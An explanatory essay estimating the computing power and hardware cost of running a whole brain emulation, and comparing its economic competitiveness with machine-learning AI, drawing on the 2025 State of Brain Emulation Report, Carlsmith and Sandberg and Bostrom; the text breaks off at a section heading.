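# The cost of whole brain emulation and its economic competitiveness against machine-learning AI

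## Two routes to machine labour and how their costs can be compared

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to capture its cells and their connections, and a computer would run a model of those cells. A good enough copy would behave essentially like the original. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong written with help from a language model, researchers have yet to emulate even the roundworm *C. elegans* faithfully, although they have had a complete map of its nervous system for nearly four decades.

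AI companies instead design a network, train it on data and sell access to it. Here, "engineered AI" means any system built this way, without copying a brain. Both routes could in principle produce software that does intellectual work and that its owner can duplicate, so an employer could compare their prices. The comparison needs care because the two kinds of software are made differently and use computing power for different things.

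### Recording, mapping and running a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When those signals push it past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal passes to another. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists think these differences store much of what a person learns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and far more synapses.

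*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides emulation into three steps. The first is recording neural activity in a living animal. Researchers insert fine electrodes, or make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how activity elsewhere changes, which distinguishes causation from correlation. Modellers use some of these recordings to set the many model parameters that anatomy does not determine, and keep others to test the finished model.

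Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about the molecules at a synapse, which help set its strength. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it also preserves molecular labels.

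Programmers then build the model. In the simplest versions, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. More detailed versions use equations that describe the flow of charged atoms through channels in several parts of the cell. Programmers connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, compare its behaviour with the animal's, and take more measurements where the two differ.

The recording step is difficult for a human brain because no method captures the activity of every neuron across a whole mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, then applying those rules to a human connectome. The cost of the first human emulation would therefore include a good deal of research on worms, fish and flies.

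### Copying the causes or copying the outputs

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can imitate an old machine closely enough to run that machine's software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) adopted the term in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that later writers still use, and distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

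They also gave a formal version. Suppose the original system has an internal state $x$, which changes under inputs $I$ by a rule $f$ and produces outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a set tolerance. It emulates the original if $F = f$ also holds, up to a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. A table of stored correct answers might give the right outputs but would not meet the condition on $F$.

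Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, so no model could meet the strict test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. They also allow the copy to run at a different speed from the original, which greatly affects the cost.

Much of the disagreement about the cost of brain emulation starts from the choice of how much detail to copy. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy its memory and processor and ignore the voltages in its circuits, but nobody has established what can safely be ignored in a brain. A model of whole neurons, of parts of neurons or of individual molecules could each count as an emulation at its own level of detail, and each finer level requires more scanning and more computation.

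Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so the model can rely only on patterns in the text. They add that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one, since how closely its predictions match the living brain is a separate question that can be measured. They call an emulation "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

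Training a network on neural activity would narrow the gap between imitating a person's behaviour and emulating their brain, but would not close it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad), discusses training a network to predict neural activity instead of words. Dalrymple thinks this is somewhat better than imitating text, because neural activity is closer to the source of behaviour, but he still sees a serious chance that the network would go wrong in situations unlike its training data. A model built from the brain's physical structure lets researchers derive what the brain would do next with less reliance on patterns in past behaviour.

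In a 2017 paper, Daniel Eth distinguished between AI built from the ground up, AI loosely based on the principles of the brain, and the emulation of one particular brain. The first two both count as engineered AI because neither copies a brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscle.

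### How a language model is trained and run

A large language model is a network of simple artificial units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed in a stretch of it, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the network further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming problems, whose results a computer can score. Once training ends, the weights are fixed. Running the finished model is called inference. A user sends a request, and the network produces its reply one token at a time, with each new token becoming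 part of the input for the next. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines and serve many customers at once.

Brains do not separate training from running, because the synapses that transmit signals also change with use. Modellers can impose a separation by holding the synapses' long-term strengths constant. This produces a frozen emulation, which is simpler to build but cannot form lasting memories.

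### Units for the comparison

Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A common unit for amounts of hardware is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a processor that AI companies have bought in great numbers.

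An operation count is not enough to estimate cost, because two jobs that require the same number of FLOP/s may still need different numbers of H100s. The chip has special circuits for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, brain models cannot use these circuits, and memory would limit an emulation before arithmetic did.

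Costs fall into two parts. The fixed cost is the one-time cost of creating a mind or a model. For engineered AI, it is mostly research and training; for an emulation, it is research, scanning and building the model. The marginal cost is the cost of each additional hour of work, which is largely hardware and electricity. Copying spreads the fixed cost over more hours of work but does not change the marginal cost.

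A subjective hour is one hour of experienced time for an emulation, however much clock time passes. If the hardware for one emulation cost $100 per clock hour (an invented price), a subjective hour would cost $100 at human speed. If the same hardware ran the emulation five times faster, the emulation would live through five subjective hours per clock hour, at $20 each. A fivefold speed-up that needed five times as many processors would save nothing per subjective hour.

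Experienced time is still not work. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work that a skilled person does in one hour, whoever or whatever does it. If the fast emulation in the example is frozen, keeps losing the thread, and gets through only half as much in each subjective hour as a skilled person would, then a human-equivalent hour costs $40. In symbols, with $F$ for the fixed cost, $H$ for all the human-equivalent hours that every copy will ever deliver, $c$ for the hardware price of one copy per clock hour, $s$ for its speed relative to a human, and $q$ for the share of a skilled person's work that it does in each subjective hour:

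$$\text{cost per human-equivalent hour} = \frac{F}{H} + \frac{c}{s \times q}$$

A buyer can compare the two routes by their cost per human-equivalent hour, where the hours are the time a skilled person would have taken to do the same work. This doesn't require knowing whether a language model has subjective hours, which nobody knows. The unit is awkward, though, because a language model may do a person's hour of translation in seconds and then fail at another job that takes the same person an hour. Any cost ratio between the routes therefore applies only to a particular kind of work.

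### Why the price matters

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave research, philosophy, "digital immortality" and the economic impact of copyable brains as reasons for interest in emulation, but did not list safety from AI. Safety became a prominent motive as people began to expect advanced AI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a meeting report from a non-profit that backs early-stage technology, presents emulation as a source of software that would share human values because it copies a human. According to the report, the strategy depends on three conditions: that advanced AI is not about to arrive, that a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and that the effort would not create new dangers. Foresight has since set up grants and a grand prize for emulation, according to its *Advancing Safe AI*.

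Proponents see more than one use for emulation. The host of the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan suggests that, while others try to make safety researchers more productive, one could upload them and run them faster. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon treats emulation as a platform for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, rather than as a stable end point.

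The bet is risky. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a complete success would be very helpful, but warns that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would mainly give useful ideas to the builders of other AI. *Whole brain emulation*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that emulations may turn out less intelligent than other AI, in which case people might build the other AI anyway and the world would go through two dangerous transitions. Schons took up the subject in the hope of making AI safer, but writes that the pace of AI development has left him less certain of this.

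Price matters because a safe system protects people only if it is used. If engineered AI can do the same work for far less, firms have a strong reason to buy it, and a firm that holds out for the safer product risks losing business to competitors that do not. Rao (2024), in *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, the report of Foresight's 2024 meeting, remarks that calls for safety had already "taken a backseat to competitive pursuit". At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell, of the computing company Vast.ai, called this problem the economic parity challenge, meaning that an emulation's total cost, which he broke down into scanning, imaging and running, must be no higher than the cost of AGI.

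Some of the proposals do not require emulations to reach cost parity. Emulations meant to do the world's ordinary office work must match the market price or come close. But a few dozen emulated researchers who check the work of cheaper AI could cost much more per hour and still be worth having, as long as somebody can afford enough of their time. Someone who wants to study how human values work in a single emulation cares mostly about the fixed cost. Regulation could also change the comparison, since a worldwide halt to further AI development would remove the cheaper rival for as long as it lasted.

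Comparing the two routes requires knowing what each costs per unit of useful work, with fixed and marginal costs separated, and whether a cheaper emulation keeps what made emulation attractive. Rao contrasts high-fidelity projects with low-fidelity ones, which work from partial data and whose proponents promise faster and cheaper results. Engineers could also freeze the synapses, simplify the neurons, or use distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. Each saving makes the product somewhat less a copy of the brain's causal processes and more an imitation of its outputs. The LessWrong essay guesses that a distilled model could match a person's responses over the next few seconds at a tolerable cost, but is much less confident that it would stay true to that person's memories and beliefs over months or years.

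## Operation counts: the computing power needed to emulate a human brain

Nobody can measure what a human emulation costs to run, because nobody has built one. Researchers instead estimate the computing power it would need with an operation count. They choose a mathematical model for each part of the brain, work out how many arithmetic steps it takes to update that part once, and multiply:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{number of elements} \times \text{operations per update} \times \text{updates per second}$$

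The elements can be neurons, synapses, sections of a neuron or single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, gives a range of $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP/s. Much of that spread comes from differences in what authors chose to count.

### The arithmetic of one neuron and one synapse

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the cheapest models in common use. It treats the cell's membrane as a leaky electrical store. Incoming current $I$ raises the voltage $u$, which drains back towards a resting value $u_{\text{rest}}$ at a rate set by $\tau$. A program advances the voltage by a small time step $\Delta t$ with

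$$u \leftarrow u + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,(u_{\text{rest}} - u + RI)$$

where $R$ is the membrane's resistance. If $u$ passes a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. With $\Delta t/\tau$ worked out in advance, one update takes five arithmetic operations and a comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues put the practical cost at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The model is too simple to produce bursts of spikes or a shifting threshold, both of which occur in real neurons.

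The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, which allows it to reproduce bursts and several other firing patterns. It needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps and hundreds or thousands with small ones. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, simulates the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. It needs a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

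All three models treat the neuron as a single point. Modellers who want a cell's branches to behave differently from its body divide the cell into compartments and solve the equations in each one. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, although some models have thousands. The finest-scale method, molecular dynamics, simulates individual atoms, but even powerful computers can simulate only a few microseconds of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to supply parameters for simpler models rather than to run a brain emulation.

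Synapse models vary in the same way. In the simplest, a synapse is a fixed number that the program adds to the receiving neuron's input whenever a spike arrives. A more realistic version makes the response rise and fade along a curve called an alpha function. The Tsodyks–Markram model also includes short-term weakening, in which each spike uses up part of a stock of resources that then recovers. None of these models includes lasting changes in synaptic strength, so rules for long-term learning require additional operations.

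A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron. Each synapse takes little computation to simulate, but there are so many that the total computing power needed depends largely on how the emulation models them.

### The two scenarios of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated requirements for two versions of a human brain, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and Tsodyks–Markram synapses. At about 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 per synapse, the sum is:

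$$\underbrace{86 \times 10^{9} \times 3.45 \times 10^{6}}_{\text{neurons: } 3 \times 10^{17}} + \underbrace{170 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \times 10^{4}}_{\text{synapses: } 1.36 \times 10^{19}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Synapses account for 98% of the operation count. The figures per neuron and per synapse look reasonable for the models they come from. If the neuron's share is divided among five compartments, each gets about 690 operations per millisecond, which is within the usual range for Hodgkin–Huxley models. Simulators typically update all elements every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, so 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse allows eight operations per update.

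The simpler scenario has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. At 4 to 40 operations per millisecond each, the 86 billion neurons need $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, roughly a hundred to a thousand times less than the five-compartment neurons. The computation needed for the synapses does not fall as much. If the program updates each synapse separately every 0.1 milliseconds, even one operation per update requires $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Simplifying the neurons therefore saves very little computation if the program still updates every synapse at every step.

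Nearly all of those visits are wasted, because most synapses are idle most of the time. A synapse that receives one spike a second needs only one visit in that second, not 10,000. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) puts the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. His main evidence is the brain's energy supply. According to one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would consume more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

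Event-driven simulation exploits this by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues believe it could cut the total by several orders of magnitude even in the detailed scenario, where the neurons' continuous equations must still run at every time step. That looks too optimistic for a human brain, because the neurons alone need $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Even eliminating all synaptic computation would reduce the total by a factor of only about 50. The reduction could also be smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, where tracking so many events adds overhead.

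*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most recent estimate, roughly $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. It starts from the same $1.4 \times 10^{19}$, subtracts the savings from event-driven simulation and low-precision arithmetic, then adds an allowance for long-term plasticity and for delays in moving data. The lower end matches the neuron term above, which is some reassurance, but the detailed accounting is in an appendix that the paper describes as less polished and mostly written by the language model Claude.

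Once the synapses need little computation, the total depends heavily on the number of compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds. With 500 instead of five, the neurons would need $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, and event-driven synapses would not lower that figure.

### The 2008 table

Sandberg and Bostrom made the same kind of count for levels of detail from populations of neurons down to single molecules. They also estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough for each level, using separate price trends for supercomputers and commodity computers.

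| Level of detail | Elements | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Year (supercomputer trend) | Year (commodity trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | $10^{13}$ connections | 1 | $10^{2}$ | $10^{15}$ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neural network | $10^{15}$ connections | 10 | $10^{3}$ | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^{3}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 |
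| Metabolome (small molecules in each compartment) | $10^{18}$ quantities | $10^{3}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Locations of protein complexes | $10^{21}$ quantities | $10^{3}$ | $10^{6}$ | $10^{30}$ | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | $10^{25}$ molecules | $10^{3}$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ | 2111 | 2201 |

Carlsmith quotes the full range, $10^{15}$ to $10^{43}$, while Zanichelli and colleagues give $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$, which leaves out the last row. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, or $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$. Carlsmith points out that the workshop's attendees are not a neutral sample.

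The entries are rough. Carlsmith noticed an error in the spiking-network row, where $10^{15}$ connections at 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second make $10^{19}$, not $10^{18}$. The electrophysiology row labels its thousand operations as per millisecond but multiplies them as if they were per 0.1-millisecond step. Following the label gives $10^{21}$. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such errors unimportant because, on the trends they had plotted, a tenfold increase in the requirement delayed emulation by only about five years. But when comparing prices in a given year, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the estimated cost by a factor of ten.

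Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate of $10^{22}$ is higher than Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 estimate of $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ mostly because it assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Zanichelli and colleagues chose five as an illustration, because a handful of compartments can probably reproduce the main computations in a neuron's branches. No discovery between 2008 and 2025 justified using so few for a whole human brain.

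### Checking the 2008 dates

The dates in the supercomputer column do not match the stated budget. Sandberg and Bostrom calibrated that trend on Roadrunner, which delivered about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for roughly $100 million in 2008, and assumed that each dollar would buy ten times as much every 3.7 years. By their own formula,

$$\text{million FLOP/s per dollar} = 10.26 \times 10^{(t-2008)/3.7}$$

a budget of $1 million reaches $10^{18}$ FLOP/s in about 2026, $10^{22}$ in 2041 and $10^{25}$ in 2052. The printed years of 2019, 2033 and 2044 come out only with a budget of $100 million. The commodity column does fit a budget of $1 million.

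Even the corrected dates proved far too optimistic. Supercomputer rankings use a test in 64-bit arithmetic, so a fair comparison needs a later machine measured the same way. El Capitan, which began operating in 2024, reaches $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer of its generation. That is about 2,900 million FLOP/s per dollar, less than a hundredth of what the formula predicts for 2024. At that price, a machine capable of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s costs around $345 million, so the 2019 date for a $100 million budget was also too early.

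The commodity trend has been much more accurate. Its formula predicts about 1,500 million FLOP/s per dollar for late 2024, within a factor of two of the El Capitan figure. It is also close for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that Carlsmith lists at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for about $1 billion in 2020. Two machines with approximate prices are weak evidence, but they favour the later column, which gives 2042 for a million-dollar spiking network and 2068 for electrophysiology, if the trend lasts that long.

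Mixing precisions in the comparison would make Sandberg and Bostrom's price forecast look more accurate. By Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100 processor provided about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for $10,000 in 2020, so $100 million would have bought $10^{18}$ FLOP/s only a year after the printed date. But the V100 achieves that rate in 16-bit arithmetic, on matrix circuits that brain models probably cannot use. Lower precision may well be good enough for a brain. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would do for a synapse, since most estimates of the information stored in one are below 5 bits. That saving would come from the choice of model, so it is not evidence that hardware prices fell as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom expected.

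### Matching abilities instead of mechanisms

Carlsmith's own estimate is much lower than any of these except the population model. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, used four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He says the experts may have leaned towards low figures because of how he found them.

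Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic method, which bases its operation count on spikes. He assumes $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spike arrivals per second. In the simplest account, an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by the strength of the synapse, which takes one addition. Another author he cites allows 40 operations to account for how the response changes over time. Carlsmith's full range, which includes learning and determining when neurons fire, is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

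The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power needed for that job to the size of the whole brain. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that a program would need $10^9$ calculations per second to do the retina's work, and $10^{14}$ for the entire brain. Carlsmith gives such figures less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and because some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers.

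Carlsmith's limit method derives an upper bound from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because the relation between erased bits and useful arithmetic is uncertain, but he finds it hard to see how the brain could need more.

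The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated the traffic between the brain's neurons and converted it to FLOP/s using the ratio of traffic to arithmetic in eight supercomputers. The result was between $10^{16}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this result but had not checked it, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

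Most of the gap between $10^{15}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s comes from how often each synapse's operations are counted. Carlsmith counts them when a spike arrives, whereas the larger estimate includes them 10,000 times a second. If he is right that each arriving spike requires only about one addition, an event-driven emulation with simple neurons could also run on roughly $10^{15}$ or $10^{16}$ FLOP/s.

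The two counts still measure different things. Carlsmith compares his task to estimating how many bricks it would take to replace an old bridge. Studying the old bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He requires the system's outputs to be as good as a human's, but explicitly does not require continuity with a particular person. Developers of engineered AI can use any design that meets this standard, while the makers of an emulation have to preserve whatever makes a particular brain behave as it does, including parts that don't help it do a job well. Carlsmith's estimate therefore suggests that human-level engineered AI could be cheap to run, but it is only indirect evidence about emulation. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, expected the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for some tasks. On those tasks, an engineered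 system would have less room to improve on the brain's efficiency.

Experts have argued for both lower and higher figures. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Ray Kurzweil allowed up to $10^{19}$ calculations per second for a simulation that captures an individual's personality, assuming a thousand calculations per spike arrival to cover interactions in the neuron's branches. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulated worm, told Carlsmith that it is still unknown how much simplification is acceptable, so planners should use conservative, high estimates. Kurzweil's and Larson's concerns are more relevant to emulation, because a small distortion in each neuron might change the person even if it left general competence intact.

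### What the counts leave out

Both scenarios in the 2025 report describe frozen emulations, which do not learn. Adding learning would take only modestly more computation if a simple rule worked. Some existing rules strengthen a synapse when its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaken it when the spike arrives just after, which takes a few more operations per spike. But learning in living tissue also depends on gene activity, protein production, sleep and hormones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the rules for these slower processes as the critical uncertainty, because nobody knows whether formulas fitted to laboratory experiments hold for natural activity.

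The scenarios also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as neurons. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that such processes matter to the brain's performance without adding much to the computing power required. The slowness of some signals supports this view, since a chemical level that drifts over minutes hardly needs 10,000 updates a second. But if molecular details matter at every synapse, the relevant row of the 2008 table is the metabolome or lower, and the requirement rises by several orders of magnitude.

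An emulation would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for a detailed simulated body and several times that for a convincing environment. These amounts are negligible if emulating the brain takes $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, but if it takes only $10^{15}$, simulating the surroundings could take nearly as much computing power as the brain itself.

Fitting the model's parameters to recordings requires separate, mostly one-time computation. Programmers must run the model many times, and Zanichelli and colleagues give no estimate of the computation required because it varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

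All of these questions depend on the level of detail an emulation needs, which only experiments can settle. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed running models of the same system at several levels of detail to find the coarsest one that still behaves correctly. That requires a detailed model that researchers already trust, and they lack one even for *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Larson told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model yet captured half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. Without a trusted model, neuroscientists start from different assumptions. Some start with simple models that have worked and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out.

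## From operations to machines: what an hour of emulation would cost

The price of an hour of emulation is the number of processors it uses multiplied by the hourly rent for each. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates in detail that the five-compartment scenario, which needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per processor-hour. Recalculating the figures in the mostly AI-written appendix reveals several mistakes. Correcting them leaves the range roughly unchanged, but most of them make emulation look cheaper or faster than the same inputs imply.

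### Why a chip's advertised speed does not apply

An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only in its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Language models suit these circuits because their weights form dense tables of numbers, and the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and use it for many tokens. A brain's wiring is much sparser, with each neuron receiving signals from about 2,000 of 86 billion possible partners. In a matrix of all possible connections, only about one entry in 43 million would be nonzero, so tensor cores would spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero.

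A brain model therefore looks up scattered synapses on the chip's general-purpose circuits, which perform 67 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 130 trillion in 16-bit. Zanichelli and colleagues compared their scenario with xAI's computing cluster, Colossus, using its tensor-core peak of about $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. At that speed Colossus could run seven human brains, but its general-purpose circuits are about a fifteenth as fast and could not run even one in real time.

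Peak speed is a poor guide even for language models. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, the research organisation Epoch AI rates chips partly by the size and speed of their memory and the links between chips. On that basis, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much language-model work as the older H200, a much bigger advantage than its peak arithmetic speed suggests. When Epoch AI checked its estimate on a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the estimated output. Nobody has made a similar check for a human-scale emulation, and irregular memory access makes a shortfall more likely.

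### Arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth

Suppose the program updates every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step. The arithmetic alone then requires

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}}{6.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s per H100}} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

The chips must also store the synapses. The essay assumes 16 bytes for each, enough for four 32-bit numbers. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them all would take 34,000 H100s.

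Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its circuits, is a much tighter limit. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second. Reading 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second would take

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{15} \times 10^{4} \text{ bytes/s}}{3 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes/s per H100}} \approx 9 \text{ million H100s}$$

and this ignores the time needed to write the new values back. While an H100 reads one 16-byte synapse, its general-purpose circuits could perform about 350 operations. The synapse model gives them eight, so they sit idle about 98% of the time.

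With a tenfold discount for reusing data already on the chip, the paper estimates that such an emulation needs 400,000 to a million H100s. The discount is hard to justify if the chip uses each synapse's data only once per step. But the chip might be able to read that data once and advance the synapse through several steps, because signals take time to travel between neurons. Even with the discount, the processors would cost $800,000 to $2 million an hour, at $2 per H100-hour.

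Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that the main hardware obstacles to emulating mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips, rather than raw processing power.

### Shrinking the machine

Event-driven simulation gives the biggest saving. Between spikes, the synapse model's variables simply decay towards their resting values, and a formula gives the result for any interval. If a variable $x$ has resting value $x_\infty$ and time constant $\tau$, its value after a gap of length $\Delta$ is

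$$x(t+\Delta) = x_\infty + \big(x(t) - x_\infty\big)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

When a spike arrives, the program applies this formula to each of the synapse's three variables, adds the effect of the spike and passes the signal on. The essay estimates that this takes about 100 operations, mostly to calculate the exponentials. No published source gives such a figure, but there are few enough steps that the sum is easy to check. At one spike per second, a synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000.

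The synapses together now need $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s. The neurons' share is unchanged, so the total falls by a factor of about 44. The author gives a range of possible savings of 10 to 50 times, the top of which is slightly above the maximum of about 46 times that is possible without reducing the neurons' computation. The low end allows for the extra work of passing spikes between chips. The author considers this the biggest unknown because published benchmarks cover only networks that fit on a single processor.

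These figures are for a frozen emulation. Learning rules based on the timing of spikes would add little computation, but others track the calcium concentration at each synapse, which changes continuously. Updating it 100 times a second, at eight operations per update, would add $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. If capturing fast rises in calcium required 1,000 updates a second, they would add $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, more than everything else combined.

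Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed of the general-purpose circuits. The appendix counts this gain twice, once by halving the number of operations and again by dividing by the faster chip speed. Its central estimate of 5,000 H100s for arithmetic should be about 10,000. Adding up the arithmetic for neurons, spikes and learning rules gives 4,000 to 13,000 H100s, depending on how often the program updates calcium. All these estimates assume the chips run at their peak speed.

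Memory capacity benefits much less, because even an idle synapse has to be stored. Learning roughly doubles the data per synapse, bringing the total to about 5 petabytes. The author reduces this to 3.5 petabytes with 16-bit numbers, but some numbers may need to stay at 32 bits. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so a very small change in synaptic strength can be lost to rounding, and learning may consist of many such changes. Keeping all the learning data at 32 bits brings the total to 4.4 petabytes, or 55,000 H100s, which is above the published range.

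Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses. Deleting the weakest 50% to 90% would cut memory by a factor of two to ten and might have little effect on overall activity, because a brain has many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. Nobody has validated this in a detailed brain model or shown that the pruned copy would still be the same person. The price estimate assumes milder cuts, to 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 petabyte in the optimistic one, but the lower half of the price range depends on pruning.

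The appendix also dismisses memory bandwidth too quickly. At its estimate of 64 bytes per spike arrival, 170 trillion arrivals per second move 11 petabytes per second. An H100 reading scattered addresses achieves perhaps 10% to 30% of its rated bandwidth, so an unpruned brain would need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, close to the 44,000 needed to store it. Pruning reduces both numbers in proportion, so the relative margin stays the same. At three spikes per second instead of one, bandwidth could again become the tightest limit.

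### What the processors cost to rent

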